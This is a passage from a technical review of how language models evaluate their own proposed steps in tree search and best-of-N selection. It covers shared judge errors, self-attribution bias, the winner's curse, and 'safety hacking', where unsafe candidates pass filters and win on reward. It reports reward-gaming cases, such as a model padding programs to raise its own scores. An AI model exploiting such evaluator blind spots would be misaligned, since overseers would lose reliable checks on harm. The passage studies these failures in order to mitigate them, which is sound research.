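κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance about 65% of the time (64% when both are right and a little over 1% when they pick the same wrong option). If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their top choices.

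Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers from other models were correct, without a key. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Similar models may also be more accurate, which would justify part of this correlation. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

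The 0.84 figure describes how scores rise with similarity, so it can't be used as ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report a measure much closer to ρ in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They recorded whether each judge chose the wrong answer from each pair, then correlated those errors between judges. The errors of five open models, each with two rating prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21 on general preference data. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

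The group of ten judges includes only one model from each family, so two judges from the same family share weights and differ only in their prompt. The correlation between their errors was 0.08 lower than for pairs from different families on the general preference data, but 0.19 higher on a second dataset. Sharing weights therefore didn't reliably make the errors more alike, though both prompts asked for a rating and neither asked the model to propose anything.

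Confident errors may be the most widely shared. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models matched Jev's, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. An error here means a disagreement with human labels, and on graded scales the judges agreed with one another more than with those labels. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a stricter marking convention that the models share.

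Most of this evidence compares different models, and much of it concerns factual questions. It shows that correlated errors are common, but the correlation between one model's proposals and its own ratings could be higher or lower.

### One model answering and checking

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

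A lenient judge would also accept many wrong answers from other models. So each model judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing who had written them. After allowing for lenient judges and for errors that all the judges accepted, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. If a judge accepts 60% of another model's wrong answers, at those ratios it would accept 78% to 93% of comparable answers of its own.

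Favoritism could produce the same result, because a model may recognize its own style even when no name is attached. Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, so there was no text to favor. When the first answer had been wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation for most of the result.

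Over five rounds of feedback, in which each model's verdicts guided its next answer, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. For between 66.9% and 96.0% of them, depending on the dataset, the final answer was still wrong and the model accepted it. Search methods that feed the model's own reflections into later prompts, such as Language Agent Tree Search, could preserve errors in the same way unless the environment supplies a correction.

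In a comparison by the same researchers, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on questions about medical images than on general questions. A text-only tree search may therefore do better than these figures suggest.

The pattern isn't universal either. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check the steps of solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions and did better on its own. Claude marked nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it.

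A model can also have the knowledge to correct an error and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer, and defined the blind spot as

1 − (success after the error in its own answer) / (success after the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it recovers the right answer when an error is in its own message instead of the user's. A model that recovers 80% of the time from errors in the user's message but 28% of the time from the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the error is the same in both places. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models showed little or none.

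A tree search that rates steps in separate calls mostly avoids this problem, as it does self-attribution bias. But the errors in that test came from outside the model. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as the user's, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a change of format fixes only a small share of a model's natural errors. The rest may reflect missing knowledge, though the test is stricter than a search needs, because the model had to reach the right answer and an evaluator only has to reject the wrong one.

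### Why stronger models can be worse at checking themselves

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves on the model that writes the answers. They compared 37 models on nine kinds of task and defined

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts half of the wrong answers, 73% of the accepted answers are right, 13 percentage points more than without the checker. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only about 3 points.

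Models gained least from checking their own answers, and models that solved more problems gained no more than the others. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Qwen models trained to reason became much better at solving problems but gained less from checking themselves.

Lu and colleagues think this is because reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A second check then adds less, and the errors that remain are a biased sample because the first check missed them.

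The same selection could happen with harm. If a proposer considers the risks before writing each step, the harmful steps that reach the evaluator are the ones this check failed to prevent. Ding and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The model they trained on its own judgments still failed in a few cases, and it recognized the harm in almost none of them.

### Whether errors about harm are shared

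Hossain and colleagues used pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences about safety. On these pairs, the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.56 on general preferences. The three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

The models may have disagreed with the labels on the same pairs because they shared a standard of safety that differed from the labellers', not because they failed to recognize harm. That difference would be a blind spot only if the labellers' standard were better.

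Results are more encouraging when a single model fills two roles. In Ding and colleagues' test with disguised harmful requests, failing to recognize harm and answering harmfully were at most weakly correlated. In Li, Fung and colleagues' tests, agents missed about one in six of their own violations.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The disguised requests came from a set of plainly harmful ones, so a model could often identify the harm when a prompt asked about it. The disguise had mainly affected its willingness to help. When a model has to choose the safer of two answers, the difference can be much less obvious. Shared blind spots are therefore probably rarest for blatant harms and most common where the model's idea of harm is incomplete. If training never taught a model that leaving a fee out of a sales pitch is wrong, it may write a pitch that omits the fee and then rate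 it as acceptable.

Omissions of this kind generally seem hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws in chains of reasoning. Every model, like the human readers, had more trouble spotting missing premises than contradictions or made-up facts. If the proposer leaves out making a backup or asking for consent, nothing in the text prompts the evaluator to consider that step.

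### When checking is easier than proposing

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes one pass through its rows, columns and boxes. A model could therefore catch errors as evaluator that it couldn't avoid as proposer.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from the study of algorithms. It needn't apply to a language model, which may be doing something closer to retrieving similar text. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem with easily checked solutions. In one setup, GPT-4 proposed an answer, criticized it and tried again, up to 15 times. In another, an ordinary program checked the answers and told GPT-4 only whether each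 one was right.

| Problem | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Solved in one try | Solved with self-checking | Solved with a program checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

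GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph coloring, even though verifying one only requires checking that each connected pair of points has different colors. It accepted few wrong colorings, but only because it rejected almost everything. Self-checking helped only in ordinary Blocksworld.

The objection looks too strong for GPT-4's successors. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, checkers gave the largest gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. Gains were smaller on factual and specialist questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication, though mathematical, offers no comparable shortcut for checking the result. Even on the tasks where checkers helped most, models gained little from checking their own answers.

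Models can be better at checking facts than at recalling them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers themselves. Further training on unrelated facts also harmed recall more than checking. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap for real data such as basketball scores, though it closed for very widely covered facts.

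Part of the disagreement comes from which wrong answers the models had to reject. Davidson and colleagues mostly used wrong answers from outside the model, whereas the evaluator in a tree search judges mistakes that were plausible enough for the same model to generate. "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a wrong city that the model would itself give as the answer is harder to reject than either.

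After training on a changed fact, the models stopped giving the old answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct when checking. The experiment didn't test rules about acceptable conduct, but if they behave like facts, a model trained on a stricter rule might follow it when proposing steps and, when evaluating them, still pass one that follows the old rule.

How easily the evaluator can check for harm depends on the rule. It can check whether a command deletes anything outside the temporary folder by comparing the command with that explicit limit. But to judge whether a combination of medicines is dangerous, it needs the same pharmacology that the proposer lacked.

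A narrower question can sometimes turn the second type into the first. Jin and colleagues had the same model answer the medical question again without seeing its original answer. Where the two answers differed, the model wrote a neutral question about a detail in the image that would decide between them. It answered that question in a fresh call, without seeing either answer, and continued to accept the original answer only if the observation supported it. Wrong answers passed 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best method that only hid the original answer.

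In the example of the folder that holds the only backup, the equivalent question would be "is there another copy of this folder?" instead of "is this step safe?" An agent could look up the answer, but someone has to think of the question first. Jin and colleagues generate the question from a disagreement between two answers, which is less useful when both answers contain the same mistake.

### Asking the same evaluator again

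Repeating a rating, as Tree of Thoughts does, reduces random error but not an error that the evaluator makes almost every time.

Suppose an evaluator rates each harmful step several times, and the program takes a majority vote. For nine tenths of these steps, the evaluator errs only by chance, and each rating has a 20% chance of missing the harm. The remaining tenth fall in a blind spot, where each rating has a 95% chance of missing it.

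| Ratings per step | Ordinary harmful steps missed | Blind-spot steps missed | All harmful steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 99.3% | 19.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | nearly 100% | 11.8% |

More votes bring the total closer to 10%, the share of steps in the blind spot, but never below it. Within the blind spot, voting slightly increases errors because it overrides the occasional lucky objection. It also makes the verdict look more reliable, because nine matching votes seem like stronger evidence than one.

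Hossain and colleagues express the loss as the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The ten judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. If repeated ratings by one evaluator had a correlation of 0.6, three would be worth about 1.4 independent ratings and a hundred less than 1.7. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

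Stechly and colleagues found a similar limit when GPT-4 proposed answers repeatedly. Choosing the most common of GPT-4's 15 answers changed its success rate by at most two percentage points on any of the four problems. When a program picked out a correct answer from up to 15 attempts, success rose from 5% to 28% on the Game of 24 and from 16% to 40% on graph coloring. The correct answer was often among the samples without being the most common one.

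Rewording the question can help if the error depends on the wording, but it can't supply a missing fact. For the crosswords, Yao and colleagues suggest letting the model look words up. With a dictionary entry for "agend", GPT-4 could have kept a board that it would probably have rejected again if asked for more ratings.

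## What a larger search does to the evaluator's errors

Rating the same step repeatedly leaves most of an evaluator's systematic errors in place. Adding more candidates can make those errors more harmful, because the search keeps the step with the highest score, and a step can score highest because the evaluator overrated it.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose every candidate deserves a score of 0.50, and the evaluator's ratings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of five ratings will average about 0.62, and the highest of fifty about 0.72, although no candidate is better than any other. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models and defines a "hacking threshold", the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves true quality. In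 some settings there is no such threshold because quality keeps rising, while in others quality falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the reversal happens. In best-of-N sampling, a program samples N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score, so the result depends on whether the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, right answers have the higher average and wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

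N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If right answers average one point higher and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3, it comes at about 260. A test with five candidates would reveal neither.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers often varied more in their scores. The scores came from separately trained reward models, and the study did not cover harm. Harmful steps could plausibly show the same pattern when scored for success, if most are useless and a few are excellent shortcuts.

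### When 2% of proposals are harmful

Suppose that a search compares N candidates, that on every task each candidate has a 2% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and that any harmful candidate that passes the evaluator outscores all the harmless ones. If the evaluator scores only success, every harmful candidate passes, so the chance that the search chooses a harmful one is 1 − 0.98^N. If the evaluator also checks for harm and has a 90% chance of catching each harmful candidate, each candidate has a 0.2% chance of being harmful and passing, and the chance that the search chooses a harmful one falls to 1 − 0.998^N.

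| Evaluator | 5 candidates | 50 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success score only | 9.6% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Catches 90%, independently for each candidate | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Misses fixed by task: nine tasks in ten | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misses fixed by task: the tenth task | 9.6% | 64% | nearly 100% |

In the last two rows, the evaluator also catches 90% of harmful candidates overall, but it catches all of them on most tasks and none on the rest. With 50 candidates, the average risk across tasks is 6.4%, compared with 9.5% when misses are independent. Taking the majority of three ratings would cut the 9.5% to about 3%, but it can't reduce the 6.4%, because that risk comes entirely from tasks where the evaluator catches nothing. The earlier correlation formula described whether the proposer and evaluator fail together on one step, whereas this example depends on whether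 the evaluator's misses repeat across a task's candidates.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Fifty candidates is a realistic number, since Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 simulations as typical for agents that use Monte Carlo tree search.

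The assumption that harm always wins matters most. Iyengar derives an exact formula for a program that picks at random among the candidates that pass:

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that a candidate passes, and a is the chance that it passes and is also good. As N grows, success levels off at a / s. If all harmless candidates pass in the example, a is 0.98 and s is 0.982, so only about 0.2% of choices are harmful, however many candidates there are. The rise to 9.5% comes entirely from ranking the candidates that pass by a score that favors the harmful ones. A success score can favor them without any rating error, because a harmful shortcut may be the way most likely to reach the goal.

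### How accurate an evaluator has to be

The evaluator's ordinary mistakes can also cancel the benefit of tree search. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs for school mathematics. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which scores a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they gave it the right answer and made it invert its score in a fixed share of cases.

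With an accuracy of 80% or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking. At 90% its results improved sharply and it began to win.

CodeLlama-13B also rated its own programs, which is same-model self-evaluation. Given one right and one wrong program, it scored the right one higher in only 49% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset. On the easier set of database questions, the model got 62.3% right without an evaluator, 57.5% with re-ranking and 55.5% with tree search. When the evaluator was also given the result of running each query, re-ranking reached 65.5% and tree search 62.5%.

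Current models are much better evaluators than CodeLlama-13B, so its scores are of historical interest. The 90% threshold is also specific to this set-up, but the reason tree search needs an accurate evaluator applies more generally. When an incomplete program got a wrongly high score, the search hardly explored anything else. Re-ranking compares finished programs, so an early error can't remove the alternatives.

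In the same study, Chen, White and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B repeatedly revise its mathematics programs and keep the version it scored highest. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt. The model often added explanations in ordinary English, which raised the score because they shared words with the problem, but made the program impossible to run. This was repeated revision rather than tree search, but it shows that over-optimization doesn't require a separate reward model.

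In a newer test, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling at different search sizes (*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*). They counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was right. Two 7-billion-parameter models wrote the steps, and fine-tuned copies of them provided the scores. The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling for one of the models, with an evaluator trained to predict whether a partial solution will succeed.

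| Competition problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Hardest level, absent from training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with this kind of evaluator, the proposer wrote a step that could lead to the right answer, but the evaluator ranked it too low to be kept. The measure somewhat favors repeated sampling, because a real program must still pick one of the 32 solutions. Even so, the evaluator was least reliable on hard and unfamiliar problems, where search is most useful. If an evaluator made similar errors about safe but difficult plans, it could prune every harmless branch and leave only harmful ones.

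*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) reports a related failure in a trained evaluator based on Llama 3 8B. The evaluator's scores were unstable, especially on difficult problems, and could keep the search in one branch while better ones went unexplored.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found that generating many answers and having the model verify them "scales remarkably well". Comparing answers helped the model locate errors, and the method avoids early pruning because it checks complete answers. But more search doesn't necessarily remove false passes. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and human marking that persisted at every number of samples, both for complete solutions and for search over steps.

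### Safety hacking in best-of-N

The candidate-count example assumed that harmful candidates outscore harmless ones. In August 2026, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto worked out what happens when harmful candidates only sometimes score higher, in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In their setup, a model writes N answers to one prompt, a safety filter rejects some, and the program returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer is unsafe despite having passed the filter.

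For any score t, let A be the chance that one answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B be the same chance for an unsafe answer. The probability of safety hacking is then at least

(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

The bound is the probability that at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe answer does, in which case an unsafe answer must win. If safe answers never score above t, then A is zero and the bound has the same form as the candidate-count example. With B at 1%, it is then 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500.

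A second theorem shows that the probability of safety hacking approaches 100% as N grows if the highest scores belong increasingly to unsafe answers. This can happen even when the filter admits very few unsafe answers and both models have tiny average errors. A developer who knows only a filter's average accuracy therefore can't predict how safe a large search will be.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe answers that passed had lower true rewards, but their scores contained five times as much random error. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one answer to 99.96% with 8,192. When both groups' scores had the same amount of error, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 answers, because the best safe answer became more likely to win as the number of candidates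 grew.

The effect was much smaller with real models. Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model, wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and the Beaver reward model ranked them. A separate classifier labeled the unsafe ones. The percentages cover only cases in which at least one answer passed the filter.

| Answers and reward model | Only unsafe answers passed | An unsafe answer beat a safe one | Total safety hacking |
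|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 256 answers, Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| 256 answers, Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

With more answers, the program was less likely to be left with only unsafe ones, but Beaver's ranking more than canceled this benefit. Skywork, another reward model, gave its highest scores to safe answers more often, so swapping the reward model reversed the trend even though the answers and the filter were the same.

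As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which draws at random from the answers that pass. Each answer has the weight

max( 0, (r − λ) / β )

where r is its reward, limited to a fixed range, and λ is set so that the weights average 1. A large β gives the answers nearly equal weights, while a small one comes close to always choosing the top score. If a share κ of the passing answers is unsafe and the rewards span a range R, the chance of choosing an unsafe one is at most

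κ + √( (R / β) × κ(1 − κ) )

With κ at 2% and β equal to R, the bound is 16% for any number of answers. This is a weak guarantee, but results can be much better. In the simulation, with β set to 1, safety hacking stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every size.

The method can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has passed, and it loses some of the benefit of a good ranking. With Skywork and 256 answers, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for choosing the top-scoring answer.

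The filter and the reward model in these experiments were both separate from the proposer. In same-model self-evaluation, one model would supply both the harm and success ratings, and their errors might coincide more often. Harm that the model fails to detect would not lower either rating. But a safety-trained evaluator may give harm some weight even when rating success, which would help safe steps win, as Skywork's ranking did.

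### Missed dangers in repeated choices

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to search over steps, because it studies a robot program that chooses again after every few movements. A model turned camera images and instructions into candidate movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator's predictions.

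In one test, the program discarded every movement the simulator predicted was unsafe, then chose the remaining movement with the most progress. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe movements it selected rose from 95 to 161. A stricter rule based on the same predictions couldn't have prevented these errors, because the simulator had rated all of those movements safe.

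Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate simulator, it fell to 4.5%. The errors therefore removed most of the safety benefit of searching, but searching was still no worse on average than not searching. Some tasks did get worse, including one that involved placing a banana, where the violation rate rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates went from 5 to 50.

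Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random among high-scoring movements. For one kind of error, this cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised the share of safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0%. The best amount of randomness depended on the kind of error, and too much randomness removed most of the benefit of scoring.

Another remedy penalizes unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small predictor on typical answers, uses its errors to estimate how uncertain each reward is, and subtracts that uncertainty from the score. Performance then kept improving with more samples, whereas performance under ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell. For safety, this penalty would work much like a likelihood term, and would also lower the scores of cautious steps that the proposer rarely writes.

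### Depth, breadth, backtracking and stopping

A deeper search makes more choices. Suppose the program keeps one branch and chooses among five candidates at each of five levels. Under the assumptions of the candidate-count example, choosing by a success score puts at least one harmful step in the branch 40% of the time, compared with 9.6% for a single level. If the evaluator independently catches 90% of harmful steps, the five-level figure falls to about 5%.

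Depth can also help, because an evaluator that reads the whole branch rechecks the early steps each time it scores a new one. But if the search keeps only one branch, noticing the harm later helps only if the program can backtrack or stop. Keeping more branches preserves alternatives. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, keeping more branches narrowed the gap between the trained evaluator and a perfect one, whereas generating more candidates while keeping the same number of branches brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

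In Monte Carlo tree search, the effect of an evaluator's error also depends on how the search combines results. Suppose the evaluator scores nine simulations from a step at 0.5 and wrongly scores a tenth at 0.9. The step gets 0.54 if the search averages the scores, but 0.9 if it takes the maximum. Chen, White and colleagues used the maximum in their tree search. This suits a task where one correct program is enough, but it also lets one mistaken rating decide where the search goes next.

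Backtracking is most dangerous when honest routes are hard to find. Suppose a program tries steps one at a time and accepts the first that passes both a success threshold and a harm check. As before, 2% of steps are harmful and the harm check catches 90% of those. If every harmless step passes both tests, only 0.2% of accepted steps are harmful. But if the task is so difficult that only 1% of harmless steps pass the success threshold, while every harmful step does, 17% of accepted steps are harmful. The program would then reject about 84 steps on average before accepting one. In the office tasks used by Li, Fung and colleagues, an honest agent would miss its target, so a search that continued until a branch met the target could stop only at a violation.

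In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a similar pattern in programming. They sampled programs until one passed a set of basic tests, then tested that program more thoroughly. The share of wrong programs among those that passed the basic tests rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems quickly and the remaining ones were harder. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. If the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero.

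The checks in that study were tests rather than a model's ratings, but the reasoning applies to any check that sometimes passes bad work. Limiting attempts can therefore be a safety measure, if the program asks for help or gives up at the limit instead of taking the best attempt it rejected. Yano and colleagues propose setting the limit automatically by estimating the crossover point from the scores alone. Their method improved accuracy on datasets where extra samples had reduced it, but it assumes that the lower-scoring group of answers is wrong. Harmful steps with high success scores would violate that assumption.

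### When harmful proposals stay rare

Any evaluator will pick a harmless step if all fifty candidates are harmless, so safety training can protect the search even if it affects only the proposer.

The 2% in the example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, a search over 50 candidates selects a harmful one at most 0.5% of the time, even with a score that measures only success. The risk would reach 10% only with more than 1,000 candidates.

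Harmful proposals are also likely to cluster on certain tasks, which slows the growth in risk. Iyengar reports a similar pattern in correct answers. Llama 3 8B solved an average mathematics problem in 27% of attempts, so ten attempts should have solved 96% of problems if all were equally hard. They solved 61%, because the model almost never solved some problems. If harmful proposals make up 20% of candidates on one task in ten and never occur elsewhere, the average is still 2%. But the risk under a success score is 6.7% with five candidates and 10% with fifty, compared with 9.6% and 64% if harmful proposals were spread evenly across tasks. Siblings that repeat the same idea slow the growth further, because they add fewer separate chances of harm.

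Two things could weaken this protection. First, harmful requests make harmful proposals more common, as the 9.1% rate for single answers from Qwen2.5-7B shows. Second, the steps a tree search has already kept influence what the proposer writes next. Once a branch includes switching off a backup system to save space, deleting the old backups may look like the natural next step.

Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search from their theorems because the theorems require independent candidates. They suggest that repeatedly steering a model toward high scores may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they did not test this. A developer could check by measuring the share of harmful proposals at each level of the tree, before any pruning. If that share rises with depth, the low rate at the root understates the risk.

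## Scoring with a different model or a separate safety test

An engineer who distrusts a model's ratings of its own steps can instead use ratings from another general-purpose model, a panel of models, or a model trained only to score. The engineer can also make safety a fixed limit that a high success score can't override. All of these could catch errors that the model that proposed the steps would miss. But with most of them, the ratings no longer come from the weights that carry that model's safety training, so the replacement needs another way to recognize harm.

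### Swapping the roles in the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 with every combination of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| Proposer | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Using the weaker model as evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, while using it as proposer lowered the rate by 43 to 45. Proposing good steps was the bottleneck, and Yao and colleagues suggest that mixing models could save money.

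The swap provides little evidence about shared errors, because GPT-3.5 is less capable than GPT-4 as well as different from it. GPT-3.5 might have caught some of GPT-4's mistakes, but its lower ability could have hidden that benefit. Both models also come from OpenAI, so they may share some errors. The experiment measured only task success, since no move in the game can hurt anyone. Still, the result suggests that an engineer could sometimes choose an evaluator for its judgment of harm without losing much performance.

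### Another general model

Lu and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one, because their 37 models include strong and weak members of several families. Checkers improved results most when the answers came from another family. They also measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning each solution into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Reasoning training, which had made Qwen models gain less from checking themselves, made them better at checking other families' answers.

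Here, "another family" can mean another model series from the same developer, as with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The tests also covered only correctness, and the error correlations showed that models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes.

Few experiments have measured how changing the evaluator affects safety. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 check small chat models' replies to harmful requests that contained nonsense strings from the GCG attack. Sometimes the evaluators checked the requests too. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero with every evaluator, including when a model checked its own output, so using a different model could hardly have lowered it further.

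However, the requests were blatantly harmful, and the evaluators may have reacted partly to the attack strings. When judging requests alone, Vicuna and both Llama models flagged every harmless request that contained an attack string, and GPT-4 flagged 68% of them. Llama Guard 2, a version of Llama 3 trained to classify unsafe text, did worse than Llama 3 on the attacked outputs, so specialized safety training doesn't guarantee a better evaluator.

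Results are more mixed for less blatant material. In *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026), small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models rated the safety of their own responses, and then a different model rated the same responses. The two ratings matched 78.8% of the time. Llama and Gemma rated 69% to 84% of their own responses safe, while Qwen rated 94% to 99% of those responses safe. Llama was stricter than Qwen on Qwen's responses, rating 73% to 75% of them safe, compared with Qwen's own 88%.

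The simplest explanation is that Qwen had a looser standard. Self-preference can't explain the result, because Qwen was more lenient toward the other models than toward itself. Replacing a model's self-ratings with another model's ratings can therefore weaken a harm check as easily as strengthen it.

Two judge models may barely agree. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite label replies from AI counselors as harmful or not. They agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. These rates give no sign that judges favor models from their own family, although agreement rates are a weak test of that. For five of the eight counselor models, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. *ADVERSA* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 judge their own and each other's responses under attack, but its 15 conversations were too few to show a difference.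 The paper calls it an open question whether models favor their own safety responses.

*LCO* (2026) applies the idea to a search over an agent's actions. An outside model such as GPT-4o rates the safety of candidate actions, the program evolves new candidates from them, and the outside model rates those too. The rationale is that an action's safety depends on the task and the surroundings, so a general rule is hard to write.

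When a different model rates the branches, the ratings depend on that model's safety training instead of the proposer's, and only to the extent that the prompt elicits it. A prompt that asks about success does not become safer just because a different model answers it. Self-preference should mostly disappear because the evaluator wrote none of the candidates, though it could still share the proposer's preference for model-written text.

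### Several evaluators

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the most common choice among 100 people.

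The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula for effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

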